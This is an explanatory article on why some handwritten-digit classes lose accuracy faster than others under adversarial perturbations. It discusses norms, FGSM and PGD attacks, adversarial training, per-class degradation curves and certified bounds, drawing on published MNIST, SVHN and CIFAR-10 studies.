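# Why some digit classes lose accuracy faster than others under adversarial noise

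## Digits, perturbations and margins

A neural network that reads handwritten digits can classify an image correctly but misclassify a nearly identical copy. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels, chosen to cause that error, and adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct despite such changes. Researchers often report robustness as a single number for a whole test set, which can hide differences between digits. A network may recognise two digits equally well on clean images but lose accuracy faster on one of them as the permitted change grows.

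*A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024 or later judging by its references) computes how large a change each image provably withstands, using three networks and about 100 test images of each digit. One of the networks, mnist-net, recognises 96.8% of the 4s in the test set and 96.8% of the 9s, but the changes that the 4s withstand follow a different distribution from those that the 9s withstand. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the widest gap between their cumulative curves, gives 0.002 for the pair. The paper labels these values test statistics, but they read as p-values, because many pairs that it reports as different have a value of 0.000, which as a statistic would mean identical samples. The same network recognises 97.5% of the 3s and 97.5% of the 5s, and the test finds no significant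 difference between those two digits, at 0.234. Two digits with equal clean accuracy may therefore be equally robust or not, so their robustness has to be measured separately.

### The images and the networks

MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits for these experiments. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers). The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 (background) to 255 (ink). Robustness experiments usually rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.1 means about 25 grey levels. Every digit was scaled to fit a 20 by 20 box and centred, which removes most differences in size and position but leaves differences in shape and stroke. LeCun, Cortes and Burges also warn that the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so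 a study that attacks or verifies only images from the front of the file is using an easier sample.

The ten classes differ in size. *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (Newman, Kilmer and Horesh, 2017) lists the training counts. The test counts can be calculated by subtraction from the index ranges for the standard split in *An Improved Nearest Neighbour Classifier* (Setterqvist, Kruglyak and Forchheimer, 2022).

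| Digit | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,923 | 980 |
| 1 | 6,742 | 1,135 |
| 2 | 5,958 | 1,032 |
| 3 | 6,131 | 1,010 |
| 4 | 5,842 | 982 |
| 5 | 5,421 | 892 |
| 6 | 5,918 | 958 |
| 7 | 6,265 | 1,028 |
| 8 | 5,851 | 974 |
| 9 | 5,949 | 1,009 |

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MNIST* lists 6,000 training and 1,000 test images for every class, but these are averages. Digit 1 has 27% more test images than digit 5. One misclassified image therefore lowers class accuracy by 0.11 percentage points for digit 5 and 0.09 for digit 1, and accuracy over the whole test set gives the 1s more weight than the 5s.

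Most of this literature uses two kinds of small network. LeNet-style networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image, so the same filter can detect a stroke anywhere. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) attacks a version with a layer of 20 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, a pooling layer that condenses each 2 by 2 block to one value, a layer of 50 more filters, another pooling layer, 500 fully connected units and an output of ten probabilities, one per digit. Fully connected networks have no filters. They flatten the image to a list of 784 numbers and feed all of it to every unit of the first layer. Both kinds are accurate on clean digits. LeCun and colleagues list a test error of 0.95% for LeNet-5 and 1.6% for a fully connected network with 800 hidden units.

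Accuracy varies more between digits than those totals suggest, and the amount of variation depends on the network. In mnist-net, accuracy before any attack ranges only from 96.8% to 99.0%. Another network that Bosman and colleagues examined, mnist_relu_4_1024, correctly classifies 99.7% of the 1s but only 82.9% of the 8s, so part of its poor accuracy on 8s under attack is present before the attack.

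### How large a change is

A perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make, and it means nothing until someone says how to measure the change. Three norms are common:

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that change, however much each one changes.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change: square the change to each pixel, add up the squares, take the root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

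The ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose one attacker shifts four pixels by 0.5 each. The change has size 4 in ℓ0, 1 in ℓ2 and 0.5 in ℓ∞. Another attacker shifts all 784 pixels by 0.1, for sizes of 784, 2.8 and 0.1. The second change is smaller in ℓ∞ but much larger in the other two norms. An ε of 0.1 in one paper and an ε of 2 in another may therefore not be comparable if the papers use different norms, and a digit that resists small changes to every pixel may not resist large changes to a few.

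The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. Random noise moves pixels without regard to the network, whereas adversarial noise moves them in the combination that does the most damage. Suppose the right digit's lead over a rival is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with every weight of the same size w, and ignore the limits on pixel values at 0 and 1. An adversary who moves each pixel by ε against its weight cuts the lead by 784wε. If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel, most of the moves cancel and the typical change in the lead is √784wε = 28wε, so random noise of the same ℓ∞ size is 28 times weaker. Real networks are not linear, but the example explains why good results under random noise are poor evidence of adversarial robustness. The two kinds of robustness are also separate goals. Mangal (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argues that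 worst-case robustness is too strict a requirement for practical networks, and proposes requiring only that a network be robust with high probability on inputs from a non-adversarial distribution. Everything below concerns the worst case.

### Attacks, and training against them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image to raise the network's loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$. The method is fast because it takes only one step, but the direction that raises the loss fastest at the original image may no longer do so a distance ε away.

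Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size, recomputing the gradient after each step. If a step takes the image outside the perturbation budget, PGD replaces it with the nearest image within the budget. PGD takes more computation than FGSM and usually finds errors that FGSM misses.

Adversarial training turns such an attack into a source of training data. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, write the objective, after Madry and colleagues, as

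$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell\left(h_\theta(x_i'), y_i\right)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the network with weights θ and $y_i$ is the true digit of image $x_i$. For each training image PGD looks for the permitted version with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions (the outer minimum). The sum runs over images and has no term for classes, so nothing in the objective asks for equal protection of the ten digits. On MNIST, Tian and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network reached more than 95% robust accuracy overall against PGD and still had a gap of 6 percentage points between its best and worst digit.

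### Critical perturbation, margin and the degradation curve

The natural measure of robustness for a single image is its critical perturbation, the size of the smallest change, in the chosen norm, that makes the classifier wrong. The margin is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary, the surface on which two digits tie for the highest score (a later section gives the formula for simple cases). For a correctly classified image, the two are equal. A misclassified image also lies at some distance from a boundary, but its critical perturbation is zero because the classifier is already wrong.

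An attacker may want a particular wrong answer. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, the attacker wants the network to read a 0 (the source class) as a 7 (the target class). They pose the attack as a search for the smallest change that produces the target. Each image then has nine targeted thresholds, one for each wrong digit, and its critical perturbation is the lowest of them. A 9 might be close to the region of the 4s and far from the region of the 0s, and the 4s alone would determine how robust it is. Bosman and colleagues call the search over all wrong digits one-to-any verification and the search for one target one-to-one verification.

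Now take all the test images of one digit. An image stays correct under every change of size up to ε exactly when its critical perturbation is larger than ε. Per-class robust accuracy, which Bosman and colleagues call robust recall, is the share of the digit's images that pass this test:

$$A_c(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images of digit } c \text{ with critical perturbation} > \epsilon}{\text{number of images of digit } c}$$

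A digit's degradation curve plots its robust recall against ε, and the digit's critical perturbations determine the curve completely. The height at ε = 0 is the clean accuracy, because misclassified images have a critical perturbation of zero. The curve drops by one image's share at each critical perturbation and never rises. It falls steeply where many images have nearly the same margin, and it reaches 50% at the median critical perturbation. The area under it equals the mean critical perturbation. Bosman and colleagues leave misclassified images out of their plotted distributions, and they point out that anyone computing robust recall from those distributions must add those images back.

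In practice, the list of critical perturbations is seldom known exactly. A successful attack shows that an image's critical perturbation is no larger than the change it used, while a failed attack proves nothing. A verifier, a program that can prove no change within a budget causes an error, gives a lower bound. The true curve lies between these bounds. *FocusBranch* (2026) gives an ℓ0 example with a small network of 512 neurons and 100 correctly classified images. At a budget of three pixels, 90 images had no known adversarial change and the verifier proved all 90 safe, so the curve is exact there. At six pixels, 46 images had no known adversarial change and the verifier proved 29 safe, so the true robust accuracy is between 29% and 46%. A competing verifier proved only 13 of the same images safe on the same network, which would put the lower end at 13% even though the network's robustness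 had not changed.

### Two curves that cross

Consider two classes of ten images each, all correctly classified when clean, with these critical perturbations in ℓ∞ (the numbers are invented):

- Class A: 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12
- Class B: 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24

To get the robust accuracy at any budget, count the entries above it.

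| ε | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.06 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.09 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.12 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 30% |

Class B's accuracy falls from the start, while class A's holds steady at first and then drops sharply. The curves cross at ε = 0.10. An evaluator who tests only at ε = 0.06 finds B 40 percentage points less accurate than A, while one who tests only at ε = 0.12 finds the same gap in the opposite direction.

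Measured curves also cross, though Bosman and colleagues report this for two whole networks rather than two digits. Compared with mnist_relu_4_1024, mnist-net has slightly higher robust accuracy at ε = 0.012 (94.8% against 93.9%) but much lower robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 (40.4% against 71.9%).

The phrase "weak class" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean the class with the lowest robust accuracy at one stated ε, which in the example is B or A depending on ε. This reading is right when there is a good reason to care about that particular ε, for example because people would easily notice larger changes to the image.

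The class that loses accuracy "fastest" may also mean the one whose accuracy falls most steeply as ε increases. Here that is class A, whose accuracy drops from 100% to 0% between ε = 0.06 and ε = 0.12, while class B's never drops by more than 50 points over an interval of that width. The steeper the fall, the more a reported accuracy depends on the exact choice of ε. Raising the budget from 0.09 to 0.10 lowers class A's accuracy by 20 points and leaves class B's unchanged. Steepness doesn't measure overall fragility, because a class's accuracy can fall steeply at a budget well above those at which most other classes failed.

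The weakest class may also mean the one with the smallest typical margin. This definition doesn't require choosing ε, but it does require choosing an average. B is weaker by median critical perturbation (0.08, compared with 0.095 for A), but A is weaker by the mean (0.095, compared with 0.105 for B). Class B's four most robust images raise its mean, even though four others fail at 0.05 or below.

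## Which digits fail first under attack

A successful attack puts an upper limit on an image's critical perturbation, so researchers can compare digits by running the same attack on every test image. Papernot and colleagues did this in 2015 on the LeNet-style network described above and found the 1s, 7s and 9s easiest to attack. However, their attack only adds ink, and later experiments with other attacks produced different rankings.

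### Attacking LeNet two pixels at a time

For each pixel and each digit, the attack first computes how much the network's score for that digit would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Papernot and colleagues calculate these derivatives using the scores from the ten units just before the final layer, because converting the scores to probabilities makes the derivatives extreme.

Suppose the attacker wants the network to output digit t. Brightening a useful pixel raises the score of t and lowers the combined score of the other nine digits. Few single pixels do both, so the attacker considers pairs. For each pair, α is the sum of the two pixels' effects on t, and β is the sum of their effects on all the other digits. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, the attacker chooses the one with the largest −αβ. In the paper's example, one pixel raises the target by 5 but also raises the others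 by 0.1, and a second pixel lowers the target by 0.5 but lowers the others by 6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but together they give α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so −αβ = 26.55.

The attack sets both pixels to full brightness, recomputes the derivatives and looks for another pair. It stops when the network outputs t or when it has changed 112 pixels (14.5%).

Papernot and colleagues ran this on all 10,000 test images with each of the nine wrong digits as the target, 90,000 attempts in total. The network gave the target digit in 97.05% of them, and a successful attempt changed 4.03% of the pixels on average, or about 32. (Their headline figures of 97.10% and 4.02% also average in attacks on training and validation images.)

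The results varied by digit in both directions:

- As source classes, 0, 2 and 8 were hard to attack, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy.
- As target classes, 1 and 7 were very hard to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

Part of this pattern probably comes from the attack rather than the network. A 1 has little ink, so an attacker who can only brighten pixels has plenty of room to turn it into another digit, but they can't erase the loops of an 8 to leave a 1. Papernot and colleagues also tried darkening pixels, in 9,000 attempts. The success rate fell to 64.7%, with 3.62% of pixels changed on average, but they don't report results by digit, so it is unclear whether the ranking reverses when the attacker can only remove ink.

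An attack may also change a 1 so much that it is no longer a 1. In one test, online participants correctly identified the digit in 95.3% of unaltered images and in about 90% of images with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Most altered digits therefore remained readable, but these figures are averages over all ten digits, and the 1s could have been harder to read.

### The hardness measure

The success rate and the number of changed pixels both depend on the cap. With a cap of 14.5%, two pairs of digits might both succeed almost every time even though one of them needs far more pixels. Papernot and colleagues therefore define a hardness for each pair of source class s and target class t that combines results from several caps:

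$$H(s,t) = \int \bar{\delta}(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here τ is the success rate and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. To estimate it, they ran the attack with nine caps, from 0.3% of the pixels to 38.3%, using 9,000 adversarial images for each cap. Each cap k gives one success rate and one average change, and the trapezoidal rule joins the nine points:

$$H(s,t) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{8} (\tau_{k+1} - \tau_k)\,\frac{\bar{\delta}_{k+1} + \bar{\delta}_k}{2}$$

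A pair can get a lower hardness score than another even if attacks on it succeed less often at every cap, because the sum stops at the highest success rate that the attack reached. Take an invented example with three caps. As the cap loosens, the success rate for the first pair rises from 20% to 60% to 100%, and the average change rises from 1% to 2% to 4% of the pixels. Its hardness is 0.4 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%. The second pair has the same average changes but success rates of 0%, 10% and 50%, so its hardness is 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.35%.

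This flaw matters little for pairs on which the attack nearly always succeeds, which must be most of them given the 97% overall success rate. It could matter for the pairs on which the attack fails most, such as those with 1 as the target, because Papernot and colleagues also found that raising the cap above 14.5% hardly increased the success rate. They publish the hardness values as a shaded matrix without numbers, so readers can compare pairs by shade but can't correct for the flaw.

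Hardness has a practical drawback too: nobody can compute it without first running thousands of attacks. As a cheaper predictor, Papernot and colleagues propose the adversarial distance of an image X from a target t,

$$A(X,t) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pixels useful for reaching } t}{\text{number of pixels}}$$

where "useful" has the meaning above and the count comes from the unaltered image, before the first step of the attack. If 78 of the 784 pixels are useful, the distance is 0.90. (In practice they counted pairs of pixels.) Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances form a matrix that resembles the hardness matrix, although they report no correlation between the two. Despite the name, it isn't a distance in any of the norms defined earlier. It counts the pixels that would help the attacker and ignores how much each would help.

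### Leaving the source class

Papernot and colleagues tracked the network's probabilities during the attack to find out why some source-target pairs required more changed pixels than others. They divided each attack into two stages: the network first stops predicting the true digit, then switches to the target. The harder pairs needed more changed pixels in the first stage, while the second stage took about the same number for every pair. They connect this with confidence, since the network classifies some source digits more confidently than others.

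The number of pixels an attack must change depends on the target digit as well as the classifier's confidence in the source digit. A 1, for example, is harder to produce than a 0. The attack chooses pixels according to the target from the first step, so even the first stage, where most of the pixel changes happen, can take a different number of changes to stop an 8 from being read as an 8 when the target is a 1 than when it is a 9.

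### The gap after adversarial training

That LeNet had no defence, but Tian and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on MNIST against 40-step PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and then attacked it in the same way. This network, mentioned earlier, had more than 95% robust accuracy overall and a class gap of 6 points. When they trained the same network on clean images, the gap was only 0.98 points, and they conclude that adversarial training makes classes more unequal.

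The 0.98-point gap is in clean accuracy and the 6-point gap is in robust accuracy, so some of the increase could come from the attack rather than the training.

Measuring robust accuracy for both networks wouldn't solve the problem at this budget, because a network without adversarial training has almost none. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST images and attacked it with 20-step PGD. At ε = 0.3 it classified only 41 of the 10,000 test images correctly (0.41%). The largest possible gap between classes would be 4.6 points, if all 41 were images of digit 5, the smallest class with 892 images. A small gap at this budget would therefore only mean that accuracy was close to zero for every digit.

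A dataset of photographed digits allows a better comparison. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from Google Street View images, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, report both kinds of error for each digit and both kinds of training. They used a residual network (PreAct ResNet18), an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, and 20-step PGD. The class gaps, in percentage points, follow from their figures by subtraction:

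| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in clean accuracy | 3.4 | 13.6 |
| Gap in robust accuracy | 0 | 34.9 |

On SVHN, adversarial training quadruples the gap in clean accuracy between digits, so it does make accuracy less even across them. The rest of the increase to 34.9 points appears only under attack. After standard training, every digit had a robust error of 100%, so the gap under attack was zero. Hummel and colleagues' network came close to the same 100% error.

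The MNIST and SVHN results don't show how much of each gap would remain with a different sample of test images. This uncertainty matters more for the 6-point gap than for the 35-point gap, and a later section calculates the sampling error.

### Are the same shapes weak in photographs?

Xu and colleagues give these errors for the ten SVHN digits, in per cent:

| Digit | Clean error, standard training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
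|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 47.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 38.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 41.9 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 13.2 | 57.1 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 62.6 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 13.4 | 55.2 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 19.8 | 73.7 |
| 9 | 5.3 | 11.4 | 57.1 |

The 8s are worst in every column and the 1s are best. Robust error includes clean errors, so subtracting the second column from the third gives the share of images misclassified only under attack, which is 53.9% for the 8s and 32.6% for the 1s. This difference accounts for about 21 of the 35 points separating the two digits in robust error, and clean errors account for the other 14.

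Xu and colleagues argue that adversarial training is hardest on classes that were already hard to classify. The 3s and 8s fit this well, with the highest error under standard training and the highest robust error. The 6s don't fit, because their clean error after standard training equals that of the 0s, but under attack they are the third-weakest digit, 15 points behind the 0s. Tian and colleagues found a gap of 37.10 points on SVHN with a similar network and budget, and their adversarially trained network often mistook 6s for 8s and 8s for 6s. This may explain the result for the 6s, since a digit that is easy to classify when clean can apparently still be close to another class.

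This order is almost the reverse of the one in the LeNet results, where 8s were among the hardest MNIST digits to attack and 1s among the easiest. But the two experiments differ in more than the dataset. Only one network had adversarial training, only one attack had to produce a chosen error rather than any error, and one attack changed a few pixels completely while the other changed all of them slightly. The last difference alone can change the ranking, as the section on digit shape explains. Tian and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying PGD training to both datasets, but they report the MNIST results for single digits only as curves and shaded matrices.

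*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) reports a third ranking on MNIST. The attack uses a generative network that draws a requested digit from 100 random numbers, and an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts those numbers until a classifier misreads the drawing. The 3s, 4s and 5s each yielded more than 50,000 successful images, and the 6s and 9s fewer than 15,000. Because these images don't start from a test image, the method has no perturbation budget and doesn't measure margin. The ranking also depends on the generator drawing the requested digit correctly. If it draws 5s poorly, they will look vulnerable regardless of the classifier.

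Nesmachnow and Toutouh suggest that 6 and 9 may be hard to attack because they look like other digits. One would expect the opposite, since a digit that resembles another should need less change to be mistaken for it.

A digit's background may matter more than its shape. Tian and colleagues gave the MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a background, and repeated the adversarial training with ε raised to 0.5. Under attack, the network mixed up digits that shared a background. The backgrounds had almost no effect on accuracy under standard training, and much less effect on clean images than on attacked ones. The house numbers in SVHN have varied backgrounds, so the weakness of the 8s there may not be entirely due to their shape.

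### Which wrong digit the network gives

The attacks on LeNet pushed every image towards each of the nine wrong digits. An untargeted attack doesn't specify the wrong digit, so the errors it causes suggest which digits lie close together. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran 40-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a network they had trained on clean MNIST images, and recorded the wrong labels.

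Their matrix has the true digit along the bottom. The numbers confirm this, because each column adds up to 100% within rounding, while the rows add up to anything from 22% to 201%. The most common errors are:

| True digit | Most common wrong label | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (39.3%) | 2 (22.8%) |
| 1 | 7 (33.0%) | 4 (23.7%) |
| 2 | 7 (26.0%) | 3 (25.0%) |
| 3 | 5 (77.0%) | 7 (8.4%) |
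| 4 | 9 (53.5%) | 8 (10.5%) |
| 5 | 9 (39.1%) | 3 (38.6%) |
| 6 | 5 (65.8%) | 0 (13.8%) |
| 7 | 3 (39.3%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| 8 | 3 (38.0%) | 5 (24.1%) |
| 9 | 4 (47.5%) | 8 (19.2%) |

These percentages are shares of each digit's misclassified images, so they show how concentrated the errors are but not which digit fails most often. Although 77% of the misclassified 3s are labeled as 5s, 3 isn't necessarily a weak class. A defense that kept 3s and 5s apart would prevent most of the errors on 3s, at least until the attack produced other errors instead, whereas the errors on 2s are spread over several digits.

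Tian and colleagues describe the confusions in their adversarially trained networks as roughly symmetric. In Zheng and colleagues' undefended network, only some confusions are symmetric. The network mistakes 4s for 9s and 9s for 4s at similar rates, but it reads 65.8% of the misread 6s as 5s and only 11.5% of the misread 5s as 6s.

The most common wrong labels also differ from the targets that were easy to reach on LeNet. Counting each true digit equally, a misread image became a 5 about 22% of the time and a 0 only 2.5% of the time, although 0 was one of the easiest targets for the ink-adding attack. These results can both be right because an untargeted attack changes the image in whatever way raises the loss fastest, so it will seldom end at a digit that can be reached but is never the nearest. The two attacks also use different norms.

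Zheng and colleagues think an attack succeeds most easily when it can reuse a digit's existing strokes. They trained a generator to draw, for each layer of the network, a digit containing the information the layer still held for classification. For a 0 that the network misread as a 6, the drawings changed gradually from layer to layer and kept most of the original outline. For a 7 misread as a 3, the final drawing looked like a curved 7. The drawings fit the explanation but don't test it, because the generator is trained to draw something the classifier would label the same way.

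### How a weak attack distorts the gap

Every robust accuracy in this section is measured with an attack, so it may be too high. A class gap is the difference between two of these figures, so the true gap may be larger or smaller than the measured one.

The overestimates can be big. Hummel and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with both FGSM and PGD:

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Difference in points |
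|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

At ε = 0.15, the model classifies about 2,770 more images correctly under FGSM than under PGD. The reported results are only averages, so those images could be spread evenly over the ten digits or belong mostly to three or four of them. These two cases would affect the accuracy gap between digit classes very differently.

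Tian and colleagues found that a stronger attack widened the gap between classes on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and automobiles. On a network with standard PGD training, replacing FGSM with PGD lowered accuracy on automobiles, the most robust class, from 81.2% to 71.6%. Accuracy on cats, the weakest, fell from 41.5% to 25.3%, so the gap grew from 39.7 points to 46.3. The gap also grew for the three other defences they tested. An attack even weaker than FGSM, which transferred perturbations computed on a different network, produced a gap of only 19.4 points, compared with 46.3 for an attack that could query the network itself.

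They attribute this to weak classes having more images near the decision boundary, which a better attack can push across. They conclude that the extra accuracy loss from stronger attacks occurs mainly in vulnerable classes, those with below-average robust accuracy. The figures support a weaker claim. When the attack changed from FGSM to PGD, the four vulnerable classes lost 14.3 points on average and the other six lost 12.7. Ships, a robust class, lost 15.4 points, more than the vulnerable dogs and birds.

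A weak attack can also overstate the accuracy gap between classes. Suppose an attack on classes A and B from the previous section's invented example succeeds only when the budget is at least 1.5 times an image's critical perturbation. At ε = 0.06, the measured gap is 30 points, while the true gap is 40. At ε = 0.09, the measured gap is 40 points, while the true gap is 10, because the attack doesn't reveal that class A's accuracy has already collapsed. Whether a weak attack understates or overstates the gap depends on where the two classes' degradation curves are steep.

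Tian and colleagues also built an attack to exploit weak classes. PGD raises the loss, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to

$$\sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y\right)$$

where y is the true class, $f_k$ is the network's score for class k and $p_k$ its probability. Each term pushes the image from the true class towards one rival, with the rival's probability as the weight. When the probabilities are nearly level, as they tend to be for images near a boundary, the push is a compromise between several rivals and may reach none of them. Temperature-PGD divides all the scores by a temperature T below 1 before converting them to probabilities. This raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. With 1/T = 5, a rival that was twice as probable as another gets 32 times its weight, and the attack heads for the leading rival.

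The effect depended heavily on the defence. For the network with standard PGD training, the new attack lowered overall robust accuracy by only 0.3 points and widened the class gap by 0.5 points. For a network trained with hypersphere embedding, a method that produces unusually even probabilities, it lowered overall accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on deer and 3.6 points on horses, and the class gap grew from 44.8 points to 54.1. Ordinary PGD had overstated both how robust that defence was and how evenly it protected the classes.

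All of this evidence comes from photographs. The MNIST network with the 6-point gap was trained with standard PGD. Temperature-PGD barely affected networks trained that way on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST gap may not change much under that attack. Tian and colleagues don't report testing the attack on digits.

### Random noise as a control

A digit might fail early because the network is sensitive to any disturbance of its images, or because an attacker can find one particularly damaging direction in which to change them. Testing with random noise of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. If the 8s lost accuracy first under both random noise and PGD, general sensitivity would be the likelier cause. If they did so only under PGD, the next step would be to examine the nearest decision boundary.

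*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) has what this test needs. It includes random Gaussian noise as well as FGSM and PGD, and lists MNIST and SVHN among its datasets, but it treats the noise as another attack rather than as a control. The experiments that supply the digit rankings and wrong labels above, from LeNet in 2015 to SVHN in 2021, used only perturbations that an algorithm had chosen to cause errors, so their results don't show whether a digit is fragile in general or only against an adversary.

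## What formal verification shows for each digit

An attack gives an upper bound on an image's critical perturbation, and a verifier gives a lower bound. A digit's robust error is therefore at least the share of its images that an attack breaks and at most the share that a verifier fails to certify.

### How a verifier proves an image safe

Take an image $x_0$ of digit y. For each wrong digit t, the verifier looks for the permitted change that leaves y with the smallest lead in score:

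$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; f_y(x_0+\Delta) - f_t(x_0+\Delta)$$

If this minimum is positive for all nine wrong digits, the image is certified at ε.

Finding the exact minimum is hard because the networks in this section use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. When the permitted changes can push a unit's input to either side of zero, the verifier must consider both cases, and each such unit doubles the number of combinations.

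Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, avoid the combinations with a convex relaxation that Wong and Kolter developed. Suppose a unit's input $\hat z$ can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u. The relaxation lets the output z take any value that satisfies

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - \ell)}{u-\ell}$$

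These conditions describe a triangle that contains every output the unit can produce, so a positive minimum under the relaxation still proves the image safe. The triangle also contains outputs the unit never produces, so a negative minimum may not correspond to any real image and doesn't prove the original image unsafe.

An invented example shows how a proof can fail for a safe image. One input x ranges from −1 to 1, and the right digit's lead is 0.3 + max(2x, 0) − max(x, 0). The true lead is never below 0.3, so the image is safe. At x = 0 both units output 0, but the relaxation allows the second unit to output 0.5. The computed lead then falls to −0.2, so the proof fails.

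A complete verifier continues from there, usually by branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller regions and bounds the lead in each. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough, because the lead is exactly 0.3 for negative x and 0.3 + x for positive x. A complete verifier that runs to the end returns either a proof or an adversarial image. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units, so in practice it also leaves some images unresolved when it runs out of time or memory.

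### Certified error by digit

Zhang and Evans trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to keep its relaxed leads positive at an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2. It misclassifies 3.39% of clean test images, and the relaxation fails to certify 13.80% at that budget, including the misclassified images. This network was their baseline for cost-sensitive retraining, which a later section covers.

They give separate results for three digits, chosen as examples of low, medium and high vulnerability, and for the odd and even digits as groups. The counts and the figure for 4 and 6 can be calculated from these results.

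| True digit | Images not certified | Share of the digit's images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 3.67% |
| 2 | 148 | 14.34% |
| 8 | 217 | 22.28% |
| 4 and 6 together | 246 | 12.7% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 together | 733 | 14.45% |
| All digits | 1,380 | 13.80% |

The overall figure of 13.80% hides a sixfold difference between the 0s and the 8s.

The differences between single pairs are larger still. The relaxation fails to rule out a 9 for only 0.26% of the 1s (three images), but it fails to rule out a 4 for about 10% of the 9s and a 9 for 10.08% of the 4s. The rates for 0 to 2 (0.92%) and 6 to 5 (3.55%) fall in between. Zhang and Evans note that vulnerable pairs tend to look alike.

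These results partly agree with the attack on LeNet, where it was very hard to get other digits classified as 1 and easy to get them classified as 8. Here the network could output a 1 for at most 2.23% of the other digits' images and an 8 for at most 5.24%. Images of 0 are robust in both experiments. Images of 8 were hard to attack on LeNet but are vulnerable here, as they were in the SVHN house numbers.

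### Could loose bounds create the difference?

Zhang and Evans report no attack on this network, so its clean error of 3.39% is the only lower limit on its robust error. The upper limit is 13.80%, and part of the difference between digits could come from the relaxation.

The bounds can be looser on some digits than on others. The relaxation loses accuracy only at units whose input can fall on either side of zero, and the number of such units depends on the image. If 8s have more of these units than 0s, their computed leads will be further below their true leads.

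The relaxation can also exaggerate the gap even when it is equally loose for every image. If it understates every lead by 0.5, an image whose worst true lead is 2 can still be certified, but one whose worst true lead is 0.4 cannot, although both are robust. A digit with many images just on the safe side of a boundary will then look much weaker than it is. Because similar digits are likely to have small leads, the resemblance between vulnerable pairs is also weaker evidence that they are truly vulnerable.

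Loose bounds could explain the whole difference only if about 181 of the 217 uncertified 8s were actually safe, which would make the true robust error for 8s no higher than 3.67%. Verifiers can differ by a lot, as the *FocusBranch* example showed, and relaxations are very loose on networks not trained for certification. Zhang and Evans state that without robust training the uncertified share is 100% for every pair of digits. If that were the true vulnerability, an attacker could turn every image into any other digit at ε = 0.2. But PGD at this budget failed to cause any error on 6% of the images for Hummel and colleagues' undefended network. That was a different network, and the attack may have missed some errors, but exactly 100% for all 90 pairs seems more likely to reflect a limit of the method than the network's true vulnerability.

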